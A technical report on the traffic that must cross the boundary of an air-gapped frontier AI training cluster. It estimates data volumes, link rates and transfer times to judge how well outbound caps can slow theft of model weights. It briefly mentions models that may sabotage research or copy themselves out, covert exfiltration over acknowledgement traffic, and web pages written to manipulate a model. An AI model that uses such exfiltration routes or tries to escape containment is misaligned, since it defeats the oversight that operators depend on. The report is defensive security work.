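# What must cross the boundary of an isolated frontier AI cluster: data volumes, directions, frequency and urgency

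## The isolated cluster, its boundaries and the example used throughout

An isolated cluster is a set of AI computers with no ordinary connection to outside networks. Security researchers have proposed isolating the clusters that train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, because a foreign intelligence service may try to copy such a model and any network connection could carry the copy out. Isolation also makes the work harder, because training needs data from outside and researchers need to send in code, monitor runs and read the results. All of this has to cross the boundary, the line around a protected zone where people or equipment stop, limit or inspect traffic.

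How much data must cross the boundary, in which direction, how often and how soon affects the cluster's security as well as its research. If research needs little outbound traffic, the operator can limit the outflow so tightly that a thief would need years to get the model out. A limit that tight would halt research that needs a lot of outbound traffic, and a looser limit might not prevent the theft.

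### Weights, and why a state would want them

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts them step by step against a very large body of data, and when it ends the weights hold what the model has learned. Whoever copies them has the model. Their size follows from how many there are and how precisely the developer stores them:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

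A model with 2 trillion weights at 4 bits each takes up 1 trillion bytes, or one terabyte (1 TB). At 16 bits each, the same model takes up 4 TB. RAND (2024), a study of weight security, assumed that frontier models already needed terabytes of storage and would grow substantially. Its figure for GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, came from an interview with George Hotz of the company Tiny Corp, so it is an outsider's estimate.

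The most obvious reason to steal such a file is to save money. RAND quoted reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids paying for training, data collection and research, and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about four bytes of English). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

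Another reason is that a thief can remove a model's safety training, and the developer then has no say over who uses the model or for what (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights). The incentive to steal a model probably grows as models take over AI research. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, name a laboratory close to fully automated AI research as a primary use case for their rules. They argue that at that stage a model's value comes increasingly from speeding up internal research and less from serving customers, and that states have strong incentives to acquire the model or keep rivals from having it.

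The size of model weights is the defender's one clear advantage. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), observes that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and that moving it covertly is harder than moving an idea. Algorithmic secrets, the methods that make training work, lack this protection. Thiergart noted that such a secret may be a couple of lines of code, and a separate RAND report on algorithmic insights warns that they can leak through conversations or a visible screen. A limit on outgoing bytes can therefore protect weights but does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets, so the case for it has to rest on the weights alone.

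### Five security levels and the case for isolation

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system could be expected to withstand. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 professionals who attack opportunistically with moderate effort, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 the standard operations of the leading state-backed groups. A system at SL5 could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at SL5 as the equivalent of 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

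Defenders cannot easily rely on closing every way in against such an opponent. RAND listed 38 ways to get at weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and warned that strong protection against one category leaves the others open. It judged that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL4 benchmark therefore includes hardware limits on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. Its SL5 benchmark puts all weights except those in production use on a completely isolated network, with transfer rules strict enough to stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

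The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about the output limits. Some thought them an extremely useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to it. Part of the dispute is about how many bytes legitimate work needs to send out, a figure nobody had provided. An estimate of that traffic would help show how much a limit would hamper legitimate work, though not whether attackers could get around the limit.

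Laboratories have been a long way from SL5. RAND considered the level unattainable in 2024. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed informally, based on her own contacts, that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. In an undated project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects that, by default, SL5 will arrive too late for the first automated AI research.

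A more recent assessment, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), is more hopeful, but only about facilities that run already trained models. According to RAND, an operator could begin building such facilities to SL5 today with proven technology. The design uses hardware-enforced one-way links and accepts limited connectivity and fixed software. A research cluster cannot accept fixed software, because much of the researchers' work is changing it. This seems to be the main reason traffic is a harder problem for a research cluster than for a sealed facility that answers questions.

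### Two boundaries in the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public proposal for an isolated research cluster. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with frontier laboratories, as a set of additions to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. It is a preliminary draft (version 0.1) and covers only measures that take years to prepare. Official guidance is even newer. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, included the SL5 Standard in a workshop on AI data centres, alongside a RAND standard for SL3. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from July, examines threats and gaps and offers basic recommendations.

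Thiergart and colleagues draw two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, where models are developed, trained and used internally. This network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any external network. It may span several sites, including an office in a city far from the data centre, as long as the links between them are encrypted and each passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Staff work inside the network, and every room with access to it must meet rules modelled on those for US intelligence facilities, with no wireless devices and at least two authorised people present at all times. Outside material can enter only through a physically separate staging area, where it waits for screening.

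The inner boundary surrounds a Weight Enclave, which holds the weights of the protected models and the systems that read them. Training, inference (running a trained model), fine-tuning and direct research on a model's internals all happen there. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in the enclave. Interactive coding is prohibited, so a researcher who wants to try a small change cannot log in and type it.

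Hardware enforces an outbound cap, a physical limit on how many bytes can leave the enclave in a given time. The cap works even if nobody notices the theft. That matters more in an AI data centre than in an office. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods that work in ordinary corporate computing may be infeasible at the data rates of AI work.

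Each enclave sits in a single facility. An operator may build several but may not connect them directly by network, and any transfer too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. The paper acknowledges that this could make training across several sites infeasible or force it into unfamiliar forms. It gives the speculative example of sites that exchange their training updates once a day on disks.

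What must cross depends on which of the two boundaries is meant. Computers inside the enclave produce the training metrics that a researcher watches during a run, such as the curve that shows the model's error falling, and the researcher reads them at a desk in the SL5 Network. The metrics leave the enclave and use up part of its cap, but they stay within the network. The experiments that AI models run on their own are a larger example. Thiergart and colleagues place them in confined environments outside the enclave but within the SL5 Network, so the code that a protected model writes has to cross the inner boundary on its way out, and any results it needs have to cross back in.

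A simpler design has one boundary, with the weights and all the computing inside and the researchers outside on an ordinary company network. The table compares the two designs.

| What moves | Weight Enclave boundary | Outer boundary of the SL5 Network | Single boundary, researchers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training metrics that staff read | Outbound | Does not cross | Outbound |
| A researcher's question to the model | Inbound | Does not cross | Inbound |
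| The model's answer | Outbound | Does not cross | Outbound |
| Code for an experiment that the model runs itself | Outbound | Does not cross | Does not cross |
| Public web text for training | Inbound | Inbound | Inbound |
| Results that appear in a published paper | Outbound | Outbound | Outbound |

People's daily work sends much the same traffic across the single boundary as across the enclave boundary, because in both designs the researchers sit on the other side from the weights. But a thief who gets weights out of an enclave still has to get them off an air-gapped network. With a single boundary, the first successful crossing puts them on a company network connected to the internet, so security depends more on the cap at that boundary. The two-boundary design places more demands on staff, who must work in hardened rooms and bring in every outside paper, dataset or software package through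 staging.

Thiergart and colleagues say that an operator should set the cap according to the size of the model and the expected attacker, so that theft would take unacceptably long, but they list the specific thresholds among their open questions. They write that the idea depends on models being substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross, and that the operator needs other controls where they are not. They give no traffic volumes to check this against, and no frontier laboratory is known to have published a complete measurement of its research traffic. Anyone who wants to test the assumption therefore has to work from published file sizes, reported practice and arithmetic on a stated example.

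### Volume, rate, frequency and tolerable delay

Four measures describe a flow across a boundary. Volume is the number of bytes in one transfer. Frequency is how often the transfer has to happen. Tolerable delay is how long a transfer can wait before research or security suffers, and it serves as the measure of urgency. Rate is the number of bytes per second that the link has to carry, and it follows from volume and tolerable delay:

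required rate = volume ÷ tolerable delay

Suppose a team needs a 50-gigabyte software package inside the cluster. If it must arrive within an hour, the link has to carry about 14 megabytes per second, or 111 megabits per second in network suppliers' units (one byte is eight bits). If it can wait a day, less than 5 megabits per second is enough.

The delay researchers can accept for outbound traffic affects how quickly a thief could steal the model's weights. Suppose a 1-gigabyte results file leaves the cluster once a day. If researchers must have it within ten minutes, the link has to allow about 1.7 megabytes per second. A thief who could keep that link full around the clock would move 144 gigabytes a day and have 1 TB of weights in a week. If the researchers can wait a full day for the file, a link of about 12 kilobytes per second is enough, and the same theft would take 1,000 days. Researchers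 need 1 gigabyte a day in both cases, so an estimate of outbound volume alone cannot show whether a cap is workable.

Multiplying the volume of a transfer by its frequency gives the average traffic. When transfers are urgent but rare, this average may be far below the rate the link must support. In the ten-minute case above, the link is idle for more than 99 per cent of the day.

Physical media fit into the same scheme. A courier who delivers 100 TB of disks within a day averages more than 9 gigabits per second, but none of the data is available until the disks arrive. Disks therefore suit large transfers that can wait and are useless for a researcher waiting for an answer on a screen. On any route, the tolerable delay must cover both inspection and transfer. If screening takes 40 minutes of a permitted hour, the transfer has 20 minutes left and needs three times the rate it would need with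 the full hour.

### The example cluster

The example cluster is hypothetical, and its round numbers do not describe any particular company. Every calculation starts from the same numbers, and readers who prefer other assumptions can scale the results.

| Quantity | Assumed value | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 trillion at 4 bits each, or 1 TB | How long a theft would take |
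| Accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models | 100,000 | Machine readings going out, software going in |
| Researchers | 1,000, of whom 500 connect at once | Interactive work, metrics and results |
| Training corpus | 30 trillion tokens, or about 120 TB of text | Inbound data |
| Agents, AI models that work through a task by calling tools and running code | 30,000 | Code, results and records of the agents' work |

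The choice of 4 bits per weight is deliberately unfavourable to the defender. Developers may well keep larger, higher-precision working copies, but a thief will want the smallest version that still works, so the cap has to work against theft of that version. At 8 bits per weight, every theft would take twice as long. The corpus is large by the standard of older models. RAND repeated a rumour that GPT-4's was more than 10 TB, about a twelfth of the amount assumed here.

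In the two-boundary design, the example cluster is one Weight Enclave, and the researchers work in the SL5 Network around it. In the single-boundary design, the researchers work outside the boundary. Placing all 100,000 accelerators inside the enclave is a simplification, because the agents' experiments would need some computing power in the wider network. This simplification probably has little effect on what people read and write, but it matters for the agents, whose code crosses the enclave boundary in one design and stays inside in the other.

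Divided equally, the terabyte comes to 1 gigabyte for each of the 1,000 researchers, 10 megabytes for each accelerator, or 33 megabytes for each agent. An agent sending only plain text would have to write about 8 million tokens (6 million English words) to use up its share.

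## Direction: which research tasks are one-way and which need a reply

A dataset download is an inbound flow because the useful content travels into the cluster, but some data also has to leave. A machine inside has to request the file and, as it arrives, keep sending short messages to confirm what it has received. An ordinary download stops without these messages.

The kind of link a task needs therefore depends on both the direction of the content and whether a person or program has to wait for a reply before taking the next step. The operator can often replace a two-way connection with one-way links if nobody has to wait, but if every step depends on the last reply, both ends of the exchange usually have to be on the same side of the boundary.

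### Why an ordinary download fails on a one-way link

Suppose a researcher inside the boundary installs a software package from a public server. On an ordinary network, the install goes like this:

1. The installer asks a directory service for the server's network address and gets an answer.
2. The two machines exchange opening messages and agree on encryption keys.
3. The installer requests the package, reads which other packages it depends on, and requests those too.
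4. The server sends the files in small pieces. The receiving machine acknowledges them, and the server slows down or stops if the acknowledgements fail to arrive.

Suppose the only link is an inward-pointing data diode, a connection whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. The install fails at step 1 because the address query cannot get out. Starting the transfer from outside does not help by itself, because the server would send its opening message, receive no reply and time out. A dataset download fails for the same reasons.

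Under TCP, the internet's most common transport protocol, a receiver typically sends one acknowledgement of at least 40 bytes for every two full-size packets, which together carry about 2,900 bytes. The acknowledgements therefore add up to roughly 1.4 per cent of the inbound volume. For the example cluster's 120 TB training corpus, that is about 1.6 TB of outgoing traffic, more than the 1 TB of weights. Modern equipment often acknowledges less frequently, so the real figure may be well below this. An outbound cap that counts every byte would still have to leave room for the acknowledgements, and a compromised machine could use that room to send out other data.

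The usual remedy, which Owl Cyber Defense's *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks* describes, is a proxy computer on each side of the diode. The sending proxy exchanges data with the source in both directions as normal and supplies the acknowledgements itself. It then converts the data into a one-way format, which the receiving proxy turns back into ordinary files. The receiving side cannot request lost data again. OT Security Notes (2026), a guide to industrial security, lists two workarounds: sending everything more than once, or adding redundant data from which the receiver can rebuild lost pieces. It gives diode speeds of 10 megabits to 10 gigabits per second. The example corpus would take a little over a day to cross at the top speed and about three years at the bottom speed.

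### Turning a pull into a push

Proxies handle acknowledgements, but the researcher's request still cannot get out, so someone outside has to decide what to send. Normally, the machine that needs a file fetches it, which is called a pull. The diode requires a push instead, in which a machine outside downloads the files over its normal internet connection and sends them through the diode on a schedule. A server inside keeps a local copy, and the cluster's machines pull from it over two-way connections inside the zone.

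This is established practice for software. *Air-Gapped Sovereign LLM Ops*, an engineer's account of work for government intelligence clients, describes such a route from an internet-connected host through a diode to an isolated cluster with its own store of models. A 2022 data sheet from the diode maker Fox-IT lists copying a Windows update server as a supported use. A scheduled push also fits the SL5 Standard, which already requires outside data to wait in a staging area for screening.

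Researchers notice that they are working from a local copy when it lacks something they need. The operator can reduce such gaps by copying whole collections, as package mirrors do, though this means moving many files nobody will open. If something is still missing, a person has to carry a request out of the cluster. The request is small, since a list of 1,000 package names fits in about 20 kilobytes, but the researcher has to wait for the next delivery. The list may also reveal something about the research, because an unusual dataset or software library can hint at a method.

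### Jobs and debugging sessions

A researcher who submits a training job sends in code and settings, then reads the results hours or days later. The job can enter through one diode and the results can leave through another. If the researcher names the job in advance, the cluster doesn't need to send a receipt. Inference is similar, with a question going in and an answer coming out. RAND's design for sealed inference facilities uses both diodes and formally verified protocols (ones mathematically proven to meet their specification) between its separate zones.

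Splitting the job in this way delays error messages. An ordinary cluster rejects a job with a misspelt file name within seconds, but here the researcher learns of the mistake only when the next outbound batch arrives. Running the same checks outside the cluster before submission would catch most of these errors. Approving the results may be a bigger burden. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises that, for secret and top secret government systems, a trustworthy person, such as the chief information security officer or a delegate, review and authorise data before it is exported. An AI company with hundreds of jobs a day would need either many delegates or software that it trusts to approve routine results.

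Debugging is much harder to split. A researcher pauses a program, looks at a value, forms a guess and decides what to look at next, so each command depends on the previous reply. If a session takes 200 exchanges and each takes ten minutes to cross the boundary and come back, the session lasts about 33 hours, even though the text might fit in a megabyte. Extra link capacity would not shorten it if the ten minutes were spent on inspection.

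The practical solution is to keep the repeated exchange of code and results inside the SL5 Network. The Weight Enclave is closed to interactive coding, but Thiergart and colleagues want the wider network to support rapid prototyping with code that has not passed full human review. A researcher could debug there against a small stand-in model, then submit the corrected code for testing and signing.

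Some faults, such as those that appear only with the protected weights or when tens of thousands of accelerators run together, will probably not show up on a stand-in. For these, the researcher has to decide in advance what the program should record, then read the log outside the enclave and try again. Every new attempt needs another round of testing and signing. The SL5 Standard does not estimate how much research time this would take, and the delay could be one of the larger drawbacks of the enclave design.

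### Remote screens and text terminals

A remote desktop lets a person outside the boundary use programs running on a machine inside it. Keystrokes and mouse movements travel in, and pictures of the screen travel out. The inbound traffic is tiny. *Activity Detection from Encrypted Remote Desktop Protocol Traffic* (2020) found that each keystroke took two network frames of 92 bytes. Two one-way links could carry input and pictures separately, but the person has to see the effect of a keystroke within a fraction of a second, which leaves no time to batch either stream or have someone inspect it.

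In the single-boundary design, 500 researchers connect to the example cluster from outside at the same time. If each screen takes 5 megabits per second, they need 2.5 gigabits per second in total, and about 9 TB goes out over an eight-hour day. If each researcher instead uses a text terminal, which shows only typed commands and their output, at 1 kilobyte per second, the day's total is about 14 GB.

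The 5 megabits figure comes from Microsoft's network guidance, which recommends that much capacity for a 1920 × 1080 screen at 30 frames per second and three times as much for a 4K screen. These are capacities for a smooth picture, and actual use is often far lower. Citrix's *Design Decision* gives measured averages for several kinds of work, and Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) bandwidth requirements* gives estimates by activity. For text terminals, two old recordings, both titled *SSH* after the standard protocol for remote text sessions, provide a rough check. One shows 8,872 bytes in 17 seconds and the other 128,552 bytes in 32 seconds. Both recordings are very short, and their totals include traffic in both directions and the login.

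| Session | Kilobits per second per person | 500 people for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Text terminal, quieter recording | 4 | 7 GB |
| Text terminal, assumed | 8 | 14 GB |
| Remote desktop, office work (Citrix) | 22 | 40 GB |
| Text terminal, busier recording | 33 | 59 GB |
| Remote desktop, word processing (Microsoft) | 100–150 | 180–270 GB |
| Remote desktop, web browsing (Citrix) | 478 | 860 GB |
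| Remote desktop, 1080p video (Citrix) | 1,663 | 3 TB |
| Remote desktop, assumed | 5,000 | 9 TB |
| Remote desktop, web browsing (Microsoft, default mode) | 6,000–6,500 | 11–12 TB |

The assumption for terminals looks reasonable to within a factor of four. The assumption for screens is probably too high as a daily average for people who mostly read and write code. Office work on a Citrix desktop used less than the busier text session, because remote desktop software sends only the parts of the screen that change. *A Sustainable Remote Access Architecture for Digital Inclusion* (2026), on a project that turns old television boxes into student workstations, describes about 3.3 megabits per second per student as sufficient for software development. That figure is also available capacity, so the students' actual use may have been lower.

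Screens are still a risk despite their low average data rate, because a researcher who scrolls through a page of charts needs far more than the average for a few seconds. The link must either carry that peak or deliver a worse picture, and Microsoft's software automatically lowers image quality and frame rate when capacity runs short. An operator who provides the full 2.5 gigabits per second also lets a thief who controls the link move 1 TB in 53 minutes. At the terminals' combined 500 kilobytes per second, the same theft would take 23 days of continuous transfer, which is a large improvement but still short of the years a cap is supposed to add.

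Another advantage of text is that software can read it, which makes it easier to check for hidden content than a stream of changing pictures. *Instrumented SSH* describes how NERSC, a US government supercomputing centre, modified its login software to pass keystrokes, responses and file transfers directly to its intrusion detection systems.

Much of what researchers view on a remote screen does not have to be sent as pictures. In Citrix's video test, the average data rate fell from 1,663 to 0.49 kilobits per second when the user's device fetched and played the video itself. Similarly, the cluster can send out the numbers behind a training chart and let a computer outside draw the curve. A chart with 10,000 points at 8 bytes each takes 80 kilobytes, about as much data as a single screen at 5 megabits per second uses in an eighth of a second.

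### Moving the researchers inside

The operator can also avoid sending screen images across the boundary by having researchers work inside it, in offices on the SL5 Network. A researcher there can use a graphical desktop that runs in a distant data centre, and the images never leave the network. If the desktop runs outside the Weight Enclave, the images do not count towards the enclave's cap either.

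This worsens the staff's working conditions. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit cameras, microphones and video conferencing in these rooms, as well as windows except where safety codes require them. People enter through interlocking doors that admit only those with clearance, and anyone without the highest of five clearance levels needs a continuous escort. Vetting for that level includes a disclosure form modelled on the US government's, interviews with the candidate and references, and a new screening every 13 months. Restrictions continue after the person leaves the job.

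The highest level describes custodians of the weights, normally a small group. For ordinary researchers to work unescorted, the operator of the example cluster would have to put up to 1,000 people through the same vetting. Staff could no longer work from home, and an engineer woken by an alarm at night would have to travel to the office to look at a log. Some job candidates would probably refuse the conditions or fail the vetting. The SL5 Standard gives no estimate of these costs, which could easily exceed the cost of the network equipment.

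Researchers inside will still want to read the public web. Equipment exists in government that lets a user on a trusted network view a less trusted one. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists access to several workspaces from one device on the most trusted network as a typical use of such equipment, and Oakdoor's *Enabling Secure Browse Down* advertises one-way hardware for it. Pictures come in and keystrokes go out. If 500 people each pressed 10,000 keys a day, at two 92-byte frames per key, the keystrokes would total about 0.9 GB a day, and mouse movements would add more. The SL5 Standard's air gap rules out this kind of connection, so researchers would have to walk to a computer in an area with no network path to protected information. That area may be in the same building.

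### Agents that search the live web

Some training tasks require an agent to search the web, read what it finds and search again. Moving people inside the boundary does not help, because the replies come from the public internet. An operator could split the loop into queries that go out and pages that come back. If 30,000 agents each sent one 1-kilobyte request a minute, they would send about 43 GB a day, which is a moderate volume.

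Delay and content are more serious obstacles. A task with 50 searches takes more than eight hours if each search waits ten minutes for inspection. The operator could keep the accelerators busy with other tasks, but the results of each attempt would reach the training run much later. The agent also writes the queries and chooses where to send them, so every query is a message from inside the zone to an outside computer. Inspectors would have to judge millions of these a day.

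The SL5 Standard's air gap also rules out live access during training. The standard lists models that may try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as a threat, although this draft has no measures specific to it. Incoming web pages are also a risk because they may contain text written to manipulate a model. The standard requires screening of everything a model could take as input, but says the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

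A fixed offline collection can replace part of the live web. The operator gathers pages outside, screens them and sends them to a server inside the cluster, where a local search engine indexes them. Ten million pages with 10 kilobytes of text each take up 100 GB. The agents can then search as often as they like without any query leaving the cluster. For many experiments this is better than the live web, because two agents that send the same query get the same results, so researchers can compare the agents fairly.

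The collection can also grow if the search engine records which pages the agents looked for and failed to find. Staff can review the list and fetch the missing pages for the next delivery. A weekly list of 100,000 addresses at 100 bytes each is 10 megabytes. Each page will arrive long after the agent that looked for it has finished its task, but later agents can use it.

An offline collection cannot support research on events more recent than the last delivery. It is also a poor substitute for sites that respond to the agent's actions, such as those with booking forms, account logins or databases that build each page on request. Developers can build imitations of these sites and run them inside the cluster, but an agent trained on imitations may fail on the real ones. Testing for this requires the live web, which a protected model cannot reach from inside the air gap.

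## Inbound datasets: text, images, video, training tasks and human feedback

Apart from live web access, nearly everything a laboratory trains on can enter an isolated cluster in scheduled deliveries over a one-way link. These deliveries don't count against the outbound cap, so they are limited by the speed of the inbound link and the time screening takes.

### How many bytes a text corpus takes up

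Developers usually report the size of their training text in tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Flash model on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to the newsletter issue *DeepSeek-V4-Flash Outshines Pro, The Biggest GitHub Crawl Yet*. Other recent reports give lower figures of 12.5 trillion (*Motif 3*, 2026), 10.6 trillion (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026) and 7.1 trillion (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). The example cluster's 30 trillion is near the top of this range, though a laboratory that keeps its data secret may well use more.

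A token count is only a rough guide to how much data has to cross the boundary. A model can train on the same text several times, and several models can train on one delivery. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two models trained on the same sealed release of 805 billion tokens. Tokens also differ in length, because each developer chooses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared.

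*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes the best public match for the example corpus, a multilingual web collection built for a European academic consortium. The collection has about 30 trillion tokens, or 112 trillion characters according to the consortium's announcement (HPLT). Each character takes at least one byte, and many non-Latin ones take two or three, so the plain text takes up at least 112 TB, close to the 120 TB assumed for the example cluster. The compressed collection takes up only about 50 TB, including notes on each document.

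Three other sources allow the same calculation. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes a 15-trillion-token web corpus that takes up 44 TB on disk. The filtered version of The Stack v3, the company's code collection, has about 4.9 trillion tokens in 15.9 TB. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 48 GB sample of about 10 billion tokens used for a tokenizer.

| Text | Tokens | Size | Bytes per token |
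|---|---|---|---|
| Arcee Trinity sample | 10 billion | 48 GB | 4.8 |
| Example corpus (assumed) | 30 trillion | 120 TB | 4.0 |
| HPLT 3.0, plain text | 30 trillion | at least 112 TB | at least 3.7 |
| The Stack v3, filtered code | 4.9 trillion | 15.9 TB | 3.2 |
| FineWeb, as distributed | 15 trillion | 44 TB | 2.9 |
| HPLT 3.0, compressed | 30 trillion | 50 TB | 1.7 |

At 3.2 to 4.8 bytes per token, 30 trillion tokens of plain text would take up 96 to 144 TB. File format affects the size more than this variation in bytes per token does. Oepen, Bañón and colleagues (2025) report in *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets* that converting FineWeb to another compressed format cut its size by more than half.

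Converting the text to tokens before it crosses saves little space, and compressed text is the better form to send. A tokenized file stores each token as a number, which takes at least 18 bits with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the size Arcee chose. Software often rounds this up to 32 bits, which brings the example corpus back to 120 TB. Even at 18 bits, the corpus would take up 68 TB, more than HPLT 3.0 does as compressed text. Tokenized files are also useless to a team that later changes its tokenizer.

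### From raw crawl to training text

Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies part of the public web and gives the copies away. It announced a new crawl for every month from June 2025 to August 2026. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) announced the latest, which has 2.14 billion pages totalling 396 TB uncompressed (360 tebibytes, the binary unit Common Crawl uses).

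Few of those bytes end up in a training corpus, since a web page is mostly formatting code, menus and scripts. In *FLUX*, a company preprint, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) compared their own filters with older ones on the December 2025 crawl, which is about the same size. Combining figures from the two crawls gives an idea of how much each step removes.

| One monthly crawl | Approximate size |
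|---|---|
| Pages as fetched, uncompressed | 396 TB |
| The same pages, compressed | 93 TB |
| Text extracted from the pages, all languages, compressed | 6.4 TB |
| English text after rule-based filtering and removal of duplicates (170–192 billion tokens) | 0.7–0.8 TB |
| English text that a quality classifier accepts (40–50 billion tokens) | 0.16–0.2 TB |

A quality classifier is a small model that scores each document. The last two rows assume four bytes per token without compression. They also cover only English, so a multilingual laboratory would keep considerably more.

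Whole collections shrink in a similar way. HPLT 3.0 reduced 7.2 petabytes (PB, or thousands of terabytes) of web archives to 50 TB, a factor of 144. For the previous version, HPLT reported 4.5 PB of compressed archives, 21 TB of text after removing duplicates, and 15 TB after cleaning. Nearly all of that reduction came from extracting the text and removing duplicates.

Code shrinks less than web text because it has no web page around it. The full collection in Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* contains more than 110 TB of source code from 224 million repositories and takes up 53 TB in storage. The filtered version is about a seventh the size of the full collection. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, the full collection has grown from 6.4 TB in 2022 to 67.5 TB in 2024 and 113.7 TB now.

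### Filtering before or after the boundary

Filtering data outside the cluster reduces the volume that must be brought in. It also needs no access to the weights and runs on ordinary processors. Gowtham and colleagues measured 47 processor-hours per terabyte for their own software and about 300 for two older systems. At those rates, 7.2 PB would take 340,000 to 2.2 million processor-hours, or a day and a half to nine days on 10,000 processor cores. Raw collections also contain material an operator would want to keep out. Hugging Face warns that the full Stack v3 may contain email addresses, passwords and access keys, and *Fresh Data for Coding Models* adds that it may include malicious code.

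Filtering is part of the research, which is a reason to do it inside the cluster. A team that discards text before import cannot easily test a different filter later, and the best filter may change as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) trained small models on filtered and unfiltered web text. For models with at least 330 million weights, unfiltered text gave better results than any of the five filters once training had gone on long enough. The samples had at most 10 billion tokens and were reused during training, so the result may not hold for a frontier run, but it is still a reason to be wary of discarding text before import.

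Filtering data outside the boundary could also expose a laboratory's secrets. The machine that does it needs a copy of the filtering recipe, which may be among the laboratory's algorithmic secrets. Developers also search their training text for passages that overlap with test questions, because a model that has seen the answers will score too well. Gowtham and colleagues used public tests and found 243 documents with such overlaps among 62 million. To run this search outside the boundary, a laboratory with secret tests would have to put the questions on an internet-connected machine.

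It seems best for the operator to extract the text and remove exact duplicates outside the SL5 Network, then apply quality filters and search for test questions inside it. Extraction alone cuts the August crawl from 93 TB to 6.4 TB and reveals little about the laboratory's methods. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* sampled from a collection of 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text. At HPLT 3.0's compression, that collection would take up about 400 TB and cross a link of 10 gigabits per second (Gb/s) in under four days. Screening would probably be the main burden, since the operator would have to screen everything that enters, including text that a filter later discards.

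A team may also find that it chose the wrong extraction program. Gowtham and colleagues tried three programs on the same 10,000 raw files. One recovered half as many tokens as the other two, yet a model trained on its output scored higher. An operator should therefore keep the raw archive outside the boundary in case the team wants to extract the text again with another program.

### Transfer times for text, images and video

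The example corpus of 120 TB takes 11 days to cross at 1 Gb/s, 27 hours at 10 Gb/s and under 3 hours at 100 Gb/s. These times assume that the transfer uses the link's full capacity and that there is no inspection.

Image and video datasets can be far larger than text. Common Crawl cuts off any file at 5 mebibytes, or about eight seconds of video at 5 megabits per second, so a laboratory has to collect video separately. If the example cluster imports a million hours of video at that bitrate and a billion images of 200 kilobytes each, the video comes to 2.25 PB, almost 19 times the text corpus, and the images to 200 TB.

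| Load | Volume | 1 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 20 TB disks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0, compressed | 50 TB | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 1.1 hours | 3 |
| August 2026 crawl, raw | 93 TB | 8.6 days | 21 hours | 2.1 hours | 5 |
| Example text corpus | 120 TB | 11 days | 27 hours | 2.7 hours | 6 |
| A billion images (assumed) | 200 TB | 19 days | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 10 |
| A million hours of video (assumed) | 2.25 PB | 208 days | 21 days | 2.1 days | 113 |
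| Web archives behind HPLT 3.0 | 7.2 PB | 1.8 years | 67 days | 6.7 days | 360 |

As with text, processing video outside the cluster can reduce the amount that must cross. If half a megabit per second is enough for training, the video shrinks to 225 TB and crosses a 10 Gb/s link in about two days. If the laboratory wants only the words, transcripts of a million hours of continuous speech at 150 words a minute take up about 54 GB. Neither reduction suits researchers who want a model to understand or generate detailed video, so the inbound link may constrain their work.

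Other parts of the transfer can be slower than the link, however. Hugging Face downloaded PDF files from across the web to build *FinePDFs*, a corpus of 3 trillion tokens, and found that compressing the files held it up more than the network did. Oepen, Bañón and colleagues, who gathered 110 TB of compressed datasets on a European supercomputer, wrote their download scripts to avoid triggering speed limits at the sites that host the data. A faster diode doesn't help if files reach the sending machine no faster than the old diode could send them.

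### Shipping disks

Disks are an alternative for the largest loads, but copying takes most of the time. A 20 TB hard disk that reads and writes at 250 megabytes per second takes 22 hours to fill and another 22 to read at the other end. If the courier takes a day and the operator can copy all the disks at once, a delivery of any number of disks takes 68 hours.

In 68 hours, a 10 Gb/s link carries about 300 TB and a 1 Gb/s link about 30 TB. The disks are therefore faster than a 10 Gb/s link for the full-quality video but slower for the text corpus, and they would be faster than a 1 Gb/s link for both.

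The video needs 113 disks, however, and copying them all at once requires a bay for each disk at both ends. An operator with only ten bays at each end would need 12 batches, which would take 11 days in total to write and another 11 to read. If the courier waits for the last disk, delivery takes about 23 days, slightly longer than sending the video over the 10 Gb/s link. Sending each batch as soon as it is ready would roughly halve the delivery time.

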